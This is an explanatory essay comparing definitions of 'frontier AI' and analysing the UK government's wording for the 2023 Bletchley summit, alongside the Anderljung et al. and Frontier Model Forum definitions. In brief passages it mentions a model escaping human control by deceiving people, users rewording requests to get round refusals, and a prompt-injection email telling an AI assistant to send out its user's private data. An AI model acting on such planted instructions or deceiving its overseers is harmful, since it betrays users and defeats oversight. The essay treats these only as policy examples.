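# What counts as frontier AI: competing definitions and the UK government's wording for the 2023 AI Safety Summit

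## What the term is for, and the words needed to discuss it

"Frontier AI" is a name for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. The UK government made frontier AI the subject of the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and defined it for the summit by comparison with "today's most advanced models". Others define it by the harm a model could do, or by the amount of computation used to train it. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists these rival criteria, notes that some people call the idea hype, and concludes that there is still no agreed definition.

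### Why policymakers want a separate category

The case for special rules for the leading AI models begins with how hard it is to predict what they will be able to do. Developers train a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, mainly by having it predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Researchers can forecast rather well how much better a larger model will get at that prediction, using formulas called scaling laws. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, acknowledged that they are much worse at forecasting which useful or dangerous abilities will come with that improvement. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave examples of abilities that had improved quite suddenly as models grew, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi.

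Sceptics reply that the suddenness comes from how the tests are scored. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, steady improvement looks sudden. Anderljung and colleagues accepted part of this but answered that the exact result is often what matters (a sum is right or wrong), and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure would predict it.

Later research mostly supports the view that prediction is hard. According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), performance on a specific task more often than not follows no predictable law, though better methods may eventually fix this. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding from this line of work that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often does follow a simple law in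 controlled experiments. The refinements that developers add after the main training run then make models of similar size differ widely. A company that keeps its methods constant may therefore forecast fairly well, but forecasting is much harder for a regulator comparing several companies.

A model's abilities remain uncertain after training. No developer can test every task a model might perform, and users of released models discovered that simply asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the answers.

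A second reason for the category is that few organisations build these models. In 2023 the UK government put the total cost of developing the most capable ones in the tens of millions of pounds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can manage such a training run, and only once or twice a year, and argues that rules aimed at the largest runs would therefore burden very few firms.

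That is true of the most capable models, but less true of those just behind them. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself push the best models further, because it needs an existing teacher, but it spreads their abilities to other models cheaply. A category limited to the most capable models at any given time will therefore stay small, while one that includes every model above a fixed level of ability will keep growing.

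The last reason for a separate category is that it lets a legislature put heavy duties on a few developers and leave everyone else alone. This is one way to act on the principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that obligations should be commensurate with risk. Anderljung and colleagues propose risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts and possibly a licence, which would be excessive for the maker of a payroll program. Much existing regulation depends on where people use a product, so hospital software faces medical rules and banking software faces financial ones. This works when the supplier can tell who the users are, but a general chatbot reaches anyone with an internet connection, and other companies build their own products on top of it.

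### The basic vocabulary

A *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data, which developers can adapt to many different tasks. For example, a shop can adapt the language model behind a chatbot to answer customers' emails, and a law firm can adapt the same model to summarise contracts. A *general-purpose AI model* is a model that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as drafting a letter, translating a menu and correcting a line of computer code. The first term describes how developers make and reuse a model and the second describes what it can do, but in practice the two groups overlap so heavily that *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives them a single definition.

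Neither term means "frontier". A small model that runs on a phone may write letters and translate menus yet be far less capable than the best model of the day. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes generality, which is about the range of tasks a model can do, from frontier status, which is about its ability relative to its contemporaries.

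Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model from a *system*. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters.

*Narrow AI* performs one task or a small set of tasks, as a chess program does. Sources disagree about where narrow AI ends and general-purpose AI begins. In 2023 the UK government named two systems as narrow: DALL·E 3, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Bengio and colleagues draw the line differently and list DALL·E 3 as general-purpose AI. They also list AlphaFold 3, a later version of the protein model, because researchers can adapt models of that kind to related problems such as how proteins interact.

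*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation on numbers with a decimal point, roughly equivalent to adding 3.20 and 1.45. If 10,000 chips each carried out 10^15 operations per second for 100 days without pause, they would perform 8.64 × 10^25 operations, a little under the figure of 10^26 that recurs in American rules on AI.

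*FLOPS* with a capital S usually means floating-point operations *per second*, and the UK government's glossary defines it that way. It measures speed, whereas training compute is the total number of operations used in training. Writers often confuse the two. *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, for example, uses "FLOPS" in the name of a criterion that concerns total training compute. "Compute" alone is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the chips, their speed or the number of operations they have performed.

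### Meaning, test and duty

Arguments about frontier AI often mix up what the term means, how to decide whether a model qualifies, and what happens if it does. For example, "adult" means a mature person. In many countries, the test is whether someone has turned 18, and the consequences include the right to vote and liability for their own contracts. A legislature could change the age or the consequences independently, and neither change would alter what maturity is.

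*Frontier AI Regulation* contains all three layers. Anderljung and colleagues define the term by danger to the public, and concede that this definition is not precise enough for a regulator. In an appendix they consider possible tests, including a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but recommend none. They separately propose duties, such as risk assessment before release. Someone can disagree with the 10^26 threshold and still accept the category, and a model below it may still be dangerous.

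Mixed definitions are nonetheless common. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* describes a frontier model as cutting-edge or highly capable, adds that such models may have hazardous abilities, and says they typically stand out for their size and training compute. This is a reasonable description, but it fails as a test whenever a model meets some of the criteria and not others, such as a state-of-the-art model that turns out to be harmless.

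Vagueness does more harm in a statute than in an essay. Courts in many countries read undefined terms in their ordinary sense, which may not be what experts meant, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation.

### Five kinds of criterion

Another paper from the same institute, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, sorts the available tests by what they look at.

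The first kind uses *technical inputs*: training compute, the size or type of the training data, or the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). A developer can count these, and estimate them before training starts.

A *capability* criterion classifies a model by how well it performs, in one field or across many. This comes closer to what people care about, but nobody can measure performance until the model exists, and good tests of general ability are hard to design.

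A criterion based on *risk* classifies a model directly by how much harm it might cause. It could exempt a very able model that had proved safe, but risk is even harder to measure than ability.

The fourth kind, which the paper calls *epistemic*, depends on how well anyone understands the model. US chemicals law offers a precedent. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have manufactured in the US, and treats any substance not on it as new and in need of a licence. Under a similar rule for AI, a model would stop counting as frontier once regulators understood it well enough, even if it remained the most capable in the world.

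The last criterion is *deployment context*, meaning who uses the model and how many users it has. A model used only by government staff raises different problems from one with millions of public users. Deployment context reveals too little about a model to be the only test, so it works best as a supplement.

The list is not exhaustive. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that regulators also use a company's revenue or spending, which are facts about the developer more than about any model.

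### From compute to capability to risk

A *proxy* is something easy to measure that stands in for what one cares about. Training compute is a proxy for capability, because models trained with more compute can usually do more. Capability is a proxy for risk, because a model that can do more can generally do more harm. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that a definition that relies on two proxies in a row is especially likely to drift from its purpose.

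Suppose a town banned large engines to make its roads safer. It would be using engine size to estimate speed, and speed to estimate danger, and either estimate could be wrong. A car with a small modern engine can outrun one with a large old engine, and a fast car on a closed track endangers few people.

In AI the first step weakens as methods improve. The UK government cited research in which better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for a given result each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss it. The second step depends on matters outside the model, including the safeguards around it and how well society can defend itself. People also aim at whatever a rule measures, a tendency known as Goodhart's law, so a developer trying to stay under a compute limit has a reason to increase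 ability by other means.

This happened before with computers in the 1990s, when US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by its speed, starting at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary machines soon reached that speed. Officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, as *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts, and the controls grew steadily less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries.

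Regulators still choose proxies because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, these are easier to administer and explain, and companies can predict whether a rule will apply to them.

### Why no single definition has won

People use the term "frontier AI" to rank models, to warn of danger, and to assign legal duties. A definition that works well for one of these purposes often works poorly for another.

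If the term is used to rank models, its threshold has to move as they improve. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed figure for compute or parameters, and the boundary is expected to shift with the technology. Brundage and colleagues count general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A moving threshold is less suited to warning of danger. A model that could help a novice make a weapon would drop out of the category once it fell more than a year behind, even though it would be as useful to the novice as before. A specialised model with one hazardous skill and poor general scores would never enter the category. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this second gap and suggest that separate thresholds for specific risks could fill it.

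If the law requires precautions during training, a company must know before it starts whether the law applies, as Anderljung and colleagues stress. Under a definition based only on ranking, the answer would depend on what competitors release in the meantime. Under one based only on danger, it would depend on abilities that nobody can yet measure. Counting operations avoids both problems but still relies on the two uncertain steps between compute and risk.

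Even among lawmakers, the best definition depends on the law. A broad definition is less likely to miss a dangerous model, but it creates some needless paperwork and may drive out small companies, so the choice depends on which outcome a legislature fears more. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments sent to advisers on AI policy in California, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue that different AI policies merit different criteria for inclusion. Their example is algorithmic discrimination. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants may be old, cheap and simple, so a rule limited to the most advanced models would not cover it.

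## Two definitions from July 2023: the dangerous model and the most advanced model

Two definitions of a frontier model appeared in July 2023, about four months before the Bletchley summit. On 6 July, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models by the danger they might pose. On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which defined them by how they compare with existing models.

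### The frontier before July

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues had already offered what they called a loose definition of a frontier model in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023). They wanted developers to test models for abilities that could lead to tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and they expected such risks to concentrate at the frontier in the near term. They counted a model as frontier if it was "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and also differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. They cared about capability because a model that can do more tasks offers more ways to cause harm, and about novelty because researchers understand a new kind of model less well. Under this definition, a copy of a leading model with the same size, design and abilities would be highly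 capable but not frontier.

Danger was the reason for watching this frontier but not part of its definition, so a harmless model could be on it. In a footnote, Shevlane and colleagues conceded that anyone calculating "average capabilities" would have to choose which tests to include and how to weight them. Seven of the 21 authors also co-wrote the July paper, which made danger part of the definition.

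### A definition by danger

Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Severe risks meant significant physical harm or the disruption of key societal functions on a global scale, through misuse or accident. Their examples were a model that lets a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, one that produces persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, one with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks, and one that escapes human control by deceiving people.

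Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an AI company or its research arm among their affiliations: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI. The others came mostly from universities and think tanks. Authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer, according to a note in the paper. Much of the summit's focus drew on this paper, according to *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* (2023), a guide to the event by the law firm Bristows.

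The most important word in the definition is "could". *Frontier AI Regulation* uses it instead of "do" because many of the precautions it proposes apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Quarantine similarly holds animals that might carry a disease, because waiting for proof would mean acting too late. The word also kept the category from being empty. The paper judged that no model then in public use had sufficiently dangerous abilities, but considered it prudent to assume that the next generation might.

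Almost any large model "could" be dangerous if the word is read broadly enough. An appendix narrows the wording to models that there is "good reason to believe" could have dangerous abilities, but gives no standard for how good the reason must be.

They wanted duties to begin early because of three problems, which they named unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

Unexpected capabilities may appear during training or long after release. A customer can fine-tune a released model (train it further on their own data) or connect it to a search engine or calculator, and either step can add abilities that the developer never tested. Faults can also surface late. Years after OpenAI first released its language model GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

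The deployment safety problem is that developers struggle to restrain even the abilities they know about. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in material the model will read, such as an email with instructions for an AI assistant to send out its user's private data. Developers also cannot always tell good uses from bad, because a model uses the same skill to write a company's newsletter as it does to write propaganda.

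Proliferation is a problem because using a trained model costs far less than building one, which lets many more people misuse a model than could have made it. When Meta gave researchers access to its language model LLaMA in February 2023, users posted its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on several websites within a week. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Someone might also steal a model before its developer releases it, in which case rules that apply only at release would come too late.

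These problems make a good case for acting early, but they do not show where danger becomes "sufficient", and the authors admit that they do not know either. They considered letting an expert regulator keep and revise a list of dangerous abilities. But the list might grow until it burdened developers who posed little risk, and a company would not know before training whether its model would have any of the listed abilities. A legislature could restrain the regulator by naming factors to weigh, such as the probability and scale of the harm, but the authors expected those estimates to be "exceedingly difficult and contentious". They also found "foundation model" hard to define, because many datasets fall between those that are clearly broad, such as a large collection of web text, and those that clearly are not, such as a set of weather readings.

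They therefore suggested, as a first test, whether a model was trained with a very large amount of compute. Their figure of 10^26 FLOP was perhaps more than anyone had yet used, and they estimated that this much computing would cost nearly $100 million or more. A developer that can afford that can probably also afford to comply with the rules. They also proposed exempting models trained with less compute than this, so that universities and small companies training below the figure would know that the rules did not apply to them. They suggested that a formula could lower a threshold over time as algorithms improve, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

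### A harmless leader and a dangerous specialist

A model that leads every benchmark but is in fact harmless would at first qualify as frontier under the danger definition, because its great ability is a reason to suspect danger. If a thorough assessment then found severe harm extremely unlikely, even allowing for later improvements to the model, Anderljung and colleagues would add no restrictions on its release. If the assessment were inconclusive, they would have the developer monitor the model closely for perhaps 12 months, after which it could still be cleared. Evidence that the model is harmless can therefore end its frontier status under the danger definition, but not under a definition by position, which counts any model that leads every benchmark as frontier.

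More strangely, the danger definition excludes narrow AI systems, however dangerous they are, because they are not foundation models. The paper cites researchers who had a drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules it could find. The system generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

*Frontier AI Regulation* excludes narrow models on the grounds that anyone who builds one to design poisons intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so more targeted laws can deal with that person and courts can more easily assign liability. This is convincing for a tool built as a weapon, but less so for the paper's own example, a system that had an innocent purpose until somebody gave it a different goal. The paper's definition would, however, include a foundation model that someone could fine-tune to do the same work. It can therefore include one model and exclude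 another with the same dangerous skill because the first began with broader training.

### A definition by position

OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), a joint announcement by the Forum's founders, defines frontier models as large machine-learning models that can handle many different tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The definition does not mention danger, although the Forum's stated purpose was safety. It excludes the drug-discovery system, which performs only one kind of task.

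The word "exceed" is a problem because the best existing model cannot exceed itself. Read literally, the definition therefore excluded GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in July 2023. It covers only unreleased models, and each one stops qualifying when it is released. If "existing" also includes models that a company has finished but not released, the definition covers only models that are planned or still in training.

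This reading conflicts with the rest of the announcement, which opened membership to organisations that "develop and deploy frontier models". A deployed model already exists, so no company could meet the condition, including the four that wrote it. They presumably meant something looser. One could instead compare each model with those available just before its release. GPT-4 would then count permanently if it was the most capable model when it was released, while a rival released a month later that was slightly less capable would never count.

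Even so, the Forum's four founders probably did have future models in mind. Five days earlier, on 21 July, the White House had published voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, including all four founders. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the text, in which the commitments about particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, took this phrase as a definition of frontier models. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, written for the summit itself, also uses the future tense, describing frontier models as those that "will exceed" the capabilities of existing ones.

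Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a note by an American law firm, listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan among the models that a new one would have to surpass to be covered by the White House wording, with DALL-E 2 as the standard for image generation. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, also read the commitments as excluding GPT-4, and thought that they would probably not cover narrower systems either. The two appear to disagree about programs that only generate images, which the law firm includes and the think tank excludes.

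Loose vocabulary added to the confusion. The White House referred to "generative" models, the Forum to "machine-learning" models and Anderljung's group to "foundation" models. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that writers often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably, although they mean different things.

Limiting a rule to future models makes sense if the rule is a promise to test them before release, when testing can still change the decision. It makes much less sense for duties that continue after release, such as watching for misuse. Under the literal reading, a model would leave the category just as the public began to use it. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* avoided this with the wording "match or exceed", which includes the most advanced existing models.

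The Frontier Model Forum has since changed its definition. Its *Our mission* defines "frontier AI" as the general-purpose models that make up the state of the art, a group that shifts over time. For membership, the Forum uses a more exact test, which it had adopted by September 2024. A frontier model must outperform "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months".

The word "other" means that a model does not have to beat itself, and the 12-month delay allows several companies to qualify at once. Suppose company A releases the world's best model in January and company B releases a better one in June. A's model remains a frontier model until the following June, when B's has been in wide use for a year. A third company releasing a model in September would have to beat only the models that had already been available for a year, which would not include A's or B's. The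 Forum says it deliberately made the definition wider than the state of the art to include more of those who could contribute to its work. That is a sensible way to choose members, but it doesn't show that a model's risks begin or end at 12 months.

The new test also restores danger as a criterion to a small extent, because a model can qualify through either ordinary benchmarks or "high-risk capability assessments". A general-purpose model with middling overall scores might therefore qualify because it was unusually good at, say, cyberattacks. The membership rule has changed too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, whereas the 2023 announcement asked for organisations that were already doing both.

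### Where the definitions meet and part

The two definitions were closer in 2023 than their wording suggests. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models by danger, but some of them would have preferred a definition by position, covering development that aims at new and broad abilities, because a regulator could apply it without first judging how dangerous the result might be. To find the models that could be dangerous, the group suggested looking at those that advance the state of the art. They thought that no model then in public use was dangerous enough to qualify, so both definitions applied to the next generation of leading models.

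Their appendix also considers combining the two definitions. A regulator would take the most capable broad model that testers had shown to lack dangerous abilities, and apply the rules only to models expected to surpass it. The threshold would rise as testers cleared more capable models. The weakness is that it's hard to predict which models will surpass the cleared one. A new model might use less compute and less data but have a better algorithm, so the regulator would need detailed and often secret information to tell a trivial difference from a risky one.

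Once dangerous models exist, the two definitions would start to cover different models. Anderljung and colleagues expected that regulators would then learn to recognise training runs likely to produce the same abilities, even when the resulting models were well behind the best. The definition based on danger would therefore come to include models that are not among the most advanced. A model could also stop meeting that definition without changing. If a country became good enough at stopping engineered diseases, a model that could help to design one might no longer pose a severe risk there, although its place in a ranking of the most advanced models would stay the same.

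## The UK government's wording for Bletchley Park, phrase by phrase

The UK government's definition for the Bletchley summit ranks models against one another, as the Frontier Model Forum's does. It comes from *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short introduction to the event that the government published on its website as guidance on 25 September 2023, about five weeks before the summit. Officials updated the page three times before the delegates arrived, but only to change the date of an online question session and to add a list of attendees and a summary of preparatory meetings. The definition has the same wording in an earlier copy, the government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*.

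The government defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that meet two conditions. They "can perform a wide variety of tasks", and they "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The government said this built on definitions that companies and civil society groups already used, but did not say which ones.

Danger was the reason for holding the summit, yet it plays no part in the definition.

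### "Highly capable general-purpose AI models"

The words "highly capable" seem to matter only if the best models in the world are poor, because any model that matches good ones is already highly capable. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit shows how three OpenAI models responded to a request for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4, from 2023, suggested laying the book flat and arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square. GPT-2, from 2019, answered with a remark about collaborating on a project. GPT-2 was one of the leading language models of its day, but few people would call it highly capable.

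The words therefore set a minimum that does not depend on how capable other models are. The government never said how high that minimum was, but every leading model of 2023 clearly met it.

"General-purpose" excludes AI that does only one job. The discussion paper leaves out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, along with AlphaFold and DALL·E 3, because they "cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks". The words "as wide" make generality relative too. DALL·E 3 can draw a cat, a map or a company logo, and is narrow only compared with a model that can also write, translate and program. If the leading models keep taking on new kinds of work, a model that seemed general in 2023 may later seem narrow.

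The definition covers models, not the products people build from them. It therefore includes GPT-4 but excludes AutoGPT, the best-known AI agent of late 2023. AutoGPT combined GPT-4 with a *scaffold*, a program that has the model write a plan and carry it out step by step, using tools such as a web browser. According to the discussion paper, agents of this kind often got stuck in loops but could do some things that the models alone could not. The definition excludes such agents even where the scaffold supplied the new ability. The government did not keep strictly to the distinction between models and products, and wrote of "frontier AI systems" two sentences after defining the term.

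A model can meet the definition regardless of how its developer made it, what it cost or whether anyone can download it. A cheap model that a small company distilled from a leading one therefore qualifies if it is as capable as the leading models.

### "A wide variety of tasks"

The discussion paper lists many things that the frontier models of 2023 could do, including holding a conversation, writing working code, passing school exams, translating, summarising long documents, directing a robot and explaining why a new joke was funny. The government did not say how many of these a model had to do to count as frontier.

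Requiring a minimum number of tasks would not have helped much, because the total depends on what counts as a separate task. A model that translates among 100 languages performs one task if all translation counts as one, but 9,900 if each direction between two languages counts separately. A model that handles only computer code may write, correct, explain and test programs in dozens of programming languages. The definition gives no way to tell whether that is a "wide variety of tasks" or a single speciality.

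"Can perform" sets a low standard of quality. The government introduced its list of tasks with a warning about "varying degrees of success and reliability". *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), a companion paper by the Government Office for Science, observed that leading models solved some complex mathematical problems but failed at very simple ones. Many language models well behind the leaders can attempt most of the tasks on the list, so the requirement of variety separates general models from narrow ones but does little to separate leading models from other general ones.

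Breadth is also an odd requirement if the concern is safety. The annex attributes a model's risks to its capabilities and the way people use it, "not the breadth of tasks at which it can match human performance". The government partly addressed this problem in the introduction, where it admitted that it could not know "how narrow or general the riskiest AI systems of the future will be" and kept some narrow AI on the summit's agenda. But it treated those systems as a separate subject from frontier AI.

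### "Match or exceed"

How models rank depends almost entirely on the last part of the definition. In the discussion paper's glossary, "capabilities" means the range of tasks an AI system can perform and how well it performs them. Comparing two models therefore means comparing many abilities at once, and one model may be ahead in some and behind in others. According to the annex, OpenAI's GPT models developed language skills before basic maths skills.

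Suppose only coding and translation mattered, and two models led the world. Model A scores 90 for coding and 70 for translation, while model B scores 75 and 88. A new model, C, scores 80 for both.

If C has to equal the best score for each task, 90 and 88, it fails, but so do A and B, and no model counts as frontier AI. If the average counts, A and C both score 80, slightly below B's 81.5. If coding counts twice as much as translation, the averages become 83.3 for A, 79.3 for B and 80 for C, which puts C ahead of B. Shevlane and colleagues had admitted in May that their own definition required a choice of tests and weights. The UK government's definition required the same choice, but the government did not specify either.

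The UK definition also doesn't specify how close a model must be to "match" another. On the simple average, C is 1.5 points behind B, so whether it matches B depends on how strictly the word is read. The Frontier Model Forum later dealt with this problem by comparing models only with those already in wide use for 12 months, a time margin that the UK definition lacks.

Judging by its examples, the government may have meant "match" loosely. Its discussion paper named the models behind ChatGPT as frontier AI. At the time, OpenAI ran the free version of ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 and offered GPT-4 to paying customers. The same paper reports that GPT-3.5 scored below most humans on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored around the human median. But the government may have meant only GPT-4 and given no thought to the free version.

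The phrase "present in" is also a problem, because tools or a little more training can bring out abilities that a model did not show before. If one tester gave a model a web browser and another tested the same model without one, they could disagree about whether it matched the most advanced models.

The government could not be sure which models were the most advanced. The annex noted that companies building frontier AI may know more than outsiders about what their next models can do. The definition also does not specify whether "today's most advanced models" includes unreleased ones. Suppose a company finishes a model that beats everything on the market and keeps it for internal use. If the phrase includes this model, the best public models may no longer qualify as frontier AI, and nobody outside the company will know. If the phrase means only released models, the best public models still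 qualify, and so does the secret model, because it exceeds them.

No official body had the job of resolving such cases, but the government made a practical choice when it drew up its guest list. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI among the companies at one session on 2 November. A company's presence did not show which of its models, if any, met the definition.

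None of this did much harm at a two-day meeting of around 100 people. The participants needed a subject to discuss, and having a model that counted as frontier AI gave a company no legal duties. An exact test would also have been hard to write in 2023. The annex lists obstacles to monitoring AI from outside the companies, including disagreement between experts on how to measure progress and a shortage of good evaluation tools.

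### Which day is "today"?

"Today's most advanced models" has two possible meanings. On the *fixed reading*, it means the best models of October 2023, when the government was preparing for the summit, and those models remain the standard. On the *moving reading*, it means the best models at the time someone applies the definition.

To see the difference, suppose everyone agreed on one test of general ability, and the best model of October 2023 scored 60. In 2024 a company releases a model that scores 75. In 2025 another company releases a small, cheap model that scores 65, and in 2026 a new best model scores 90.

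On the fixed reading, all four are frontier AI at the end of 2026. No model can leave the group, because neither its score nor the standard changes. As methods improve, the group will include increasingly cheap and ordinary models.

On the moving reading, only the model that scores 90 is frontier AI at the end of 2026, unless the margin for "match" is very wide. The leaders of 2023 and 2024 no longer count, although they haven't changed. The small model never counted, although it would have been the best in the world in October 2023.

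On the fixed reading, the word "exceed" covers most of the progress since 2023, but on the moving reading it adds only models that companies have not yet finished or released, as it did in the Forum's 2023 definition.

The main argument for the fixed reading is ordinary usage, since "today" in a dated document usually means the date on the document. The annex uses the word this way when it contrasts "today's models" with future systems. The fixed reading also suits the government's worry about dangerous abilities, because a model keeps those abilities after a better one comes out.

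The documents better support the moving reading, in which "frontier AI" is not limited to the models of 2023. In the introduction, the UK government said that it was working to identify "where the frontier of AI development currently is and where it may advance to". This statement comes directly after the definition and reads as a comment on it, although the government may have been using "frontier" in its everyday sense rather than the one it had just defined. The government was also, in effect, admitting that it had defined frontier AI before establishing which models the definition covered.

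The strongest evidence that the frontier moves is a prediction in the annex. The UK government expected that open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, would almost certainly improve "behind the Frontier". If the frontier were a fixed standard, models that kept improving would eventually pass it, so they can stay behind only if it moves too. The annex also describes what frontier AI mainly consisted of "as of October 2023", which suggests that the models in the group can change.

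The government reused the phrase on later dates. A February 2024 policy paper, for example, refers to "today's most advanced models" without mentioning 2023, and its readers would naturally have taken "today" to mean that month. The UK definition is therefore better read as a moving one, in which "today" means the time of each use, though no official text states this explicitly.

### The five versions of autumn 2023

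The government published the definition in five slightly different forms before the summit. The table compares each with the main text of the introduction.

| Where the wording appears | Official status | Difference from the introduction's main text |
|---|---|---|
| UK government introduction, main text | Guidance | None: this is the version analysed above. It names no product or technology. |
| The introduction's glossary | Guidance | Adds that the models are "most often foundation models". Places them at the cutting edge of technology and notes that they can "enable narrow use cases". |
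| UK government discussion paper, main text | Research; not a policy position of the government | Same wording. Gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as the main examples, and adds that frontier AI need not rest on language models. |
| The discussion paper's glossary | As above | Omits "highly capable" and "general-purpose". |
| UK government Annex A | Research; "Not a statement of government policy" | Same wording. Describes the frontier AI of October 2023 as mainly foundation models that use very large neural networks of the transformer design. |

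The discussion paper and the annex both carry disclaimers that their analysis is not government policy. Yet the annex calls the wording the "government's chosen definition", and the discussion paper cites the introduction as the source of the definition. The definition was therefore the government's own, although the government was free to reject the two papers' predictions about AI.

Most of the differences in the table have little effect on which models are covered. The shorter glossary entry omits "highly capable" and "general-purpose", but it still excludes narrow AI by requiring a wide variety of tasks, and weak models by requiring comparison with the most advanced ones. It is hard to think of a model in 2023 that would have met only one of the two versions.

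"Most often foundation models" leaves room for other kinds of frontier AI. These might include systems built in the new ways that the annex expects, or combinations of several narrower models, which it also mentions. Such a combination could perform a wide variety of tasks without any single model having had broad training, but it might not count as a "model". The discussion paper also said that frontier AI might be based on a technology other than language models, "both today and in the future", although all three of its examples were chatbots that ran on language models.

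One sentence in the annex conflicts with the definition. It states that future systems will need new strengths to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI", including better memory, better planning, more autonomy, a better understanding of the physical world and some capacity to improve themselves after release. But on its ordinary meaning, the definition includes models that match the most advanced ones of the time, so the best models of 2023 already met it in full, and the annex calls them frontier AI throughout.

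A later paragraph offers a possible explanation when it notes that most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans at most mental tasks, would require the same list of abilities. The sentence probably describes AGI by mistake. Taken literally, it would change the definition of frontier AI from a ranking to a fixed standard that no model had yet reached.

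### Narrow AI in the Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, at the AI Safety Summit (2023). Its fourth paragraph explains the "frontier" of AI in words close to the UK's, but adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" just before "match or exceed".

The Declaration counts some narrow AI as frontier AI, which the UK had not done in its introduction. The UK had written there that the most dangerous capabilities might lie at the frontier of general-purpose AI and, in some cases, in specific narrow AI, so narrow AI was outside the frontier however dangerous it was.

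The grammar suggests that the added words make narrow AI part of the frontier, although the dashes around them mean they could also be read as an aside about another source of risk. The sentence places the risks at the frontier and mentions narrow AI partway through defining it, before the definition ends with "match or exceed". To make narrow AI a separate source of risk, the drafters would have needed something like "and also in some narrow AI". Still, delegations from 28 countries and the EU may not have weighed every preposition, and the text gives no reason for the change.

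The drug-discovery system that generated thousands of candidate poisons could not be frontier AI under the UK's own definition, because it performs only one kind of task. It could well qualify under the Declaration, though, because its capabilities could plainly cause harm.

It is less clear whether a narrow system must also match or exceed today's most advanced models. If the comparison covers every task, no narrow system could pass, because it cannot do most of what GPT-4 can do, and the words about narrow systems would have no effect. The comparison makes sense only within the system's own field, but that test is easy to pass. A good chess program would pass because it plays better chess than GPT-4, though the requirement that the capabilities could cause harm excludes it.

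The Declaration therefore combines the two approaches of July 2023. It selects general-purpose models by how their capabilities compare with those of the most advanced models, and narrow ones mainly by the harm they could cause. It does not define "relevant" or specify how much harm a narrow system must be able to cause.

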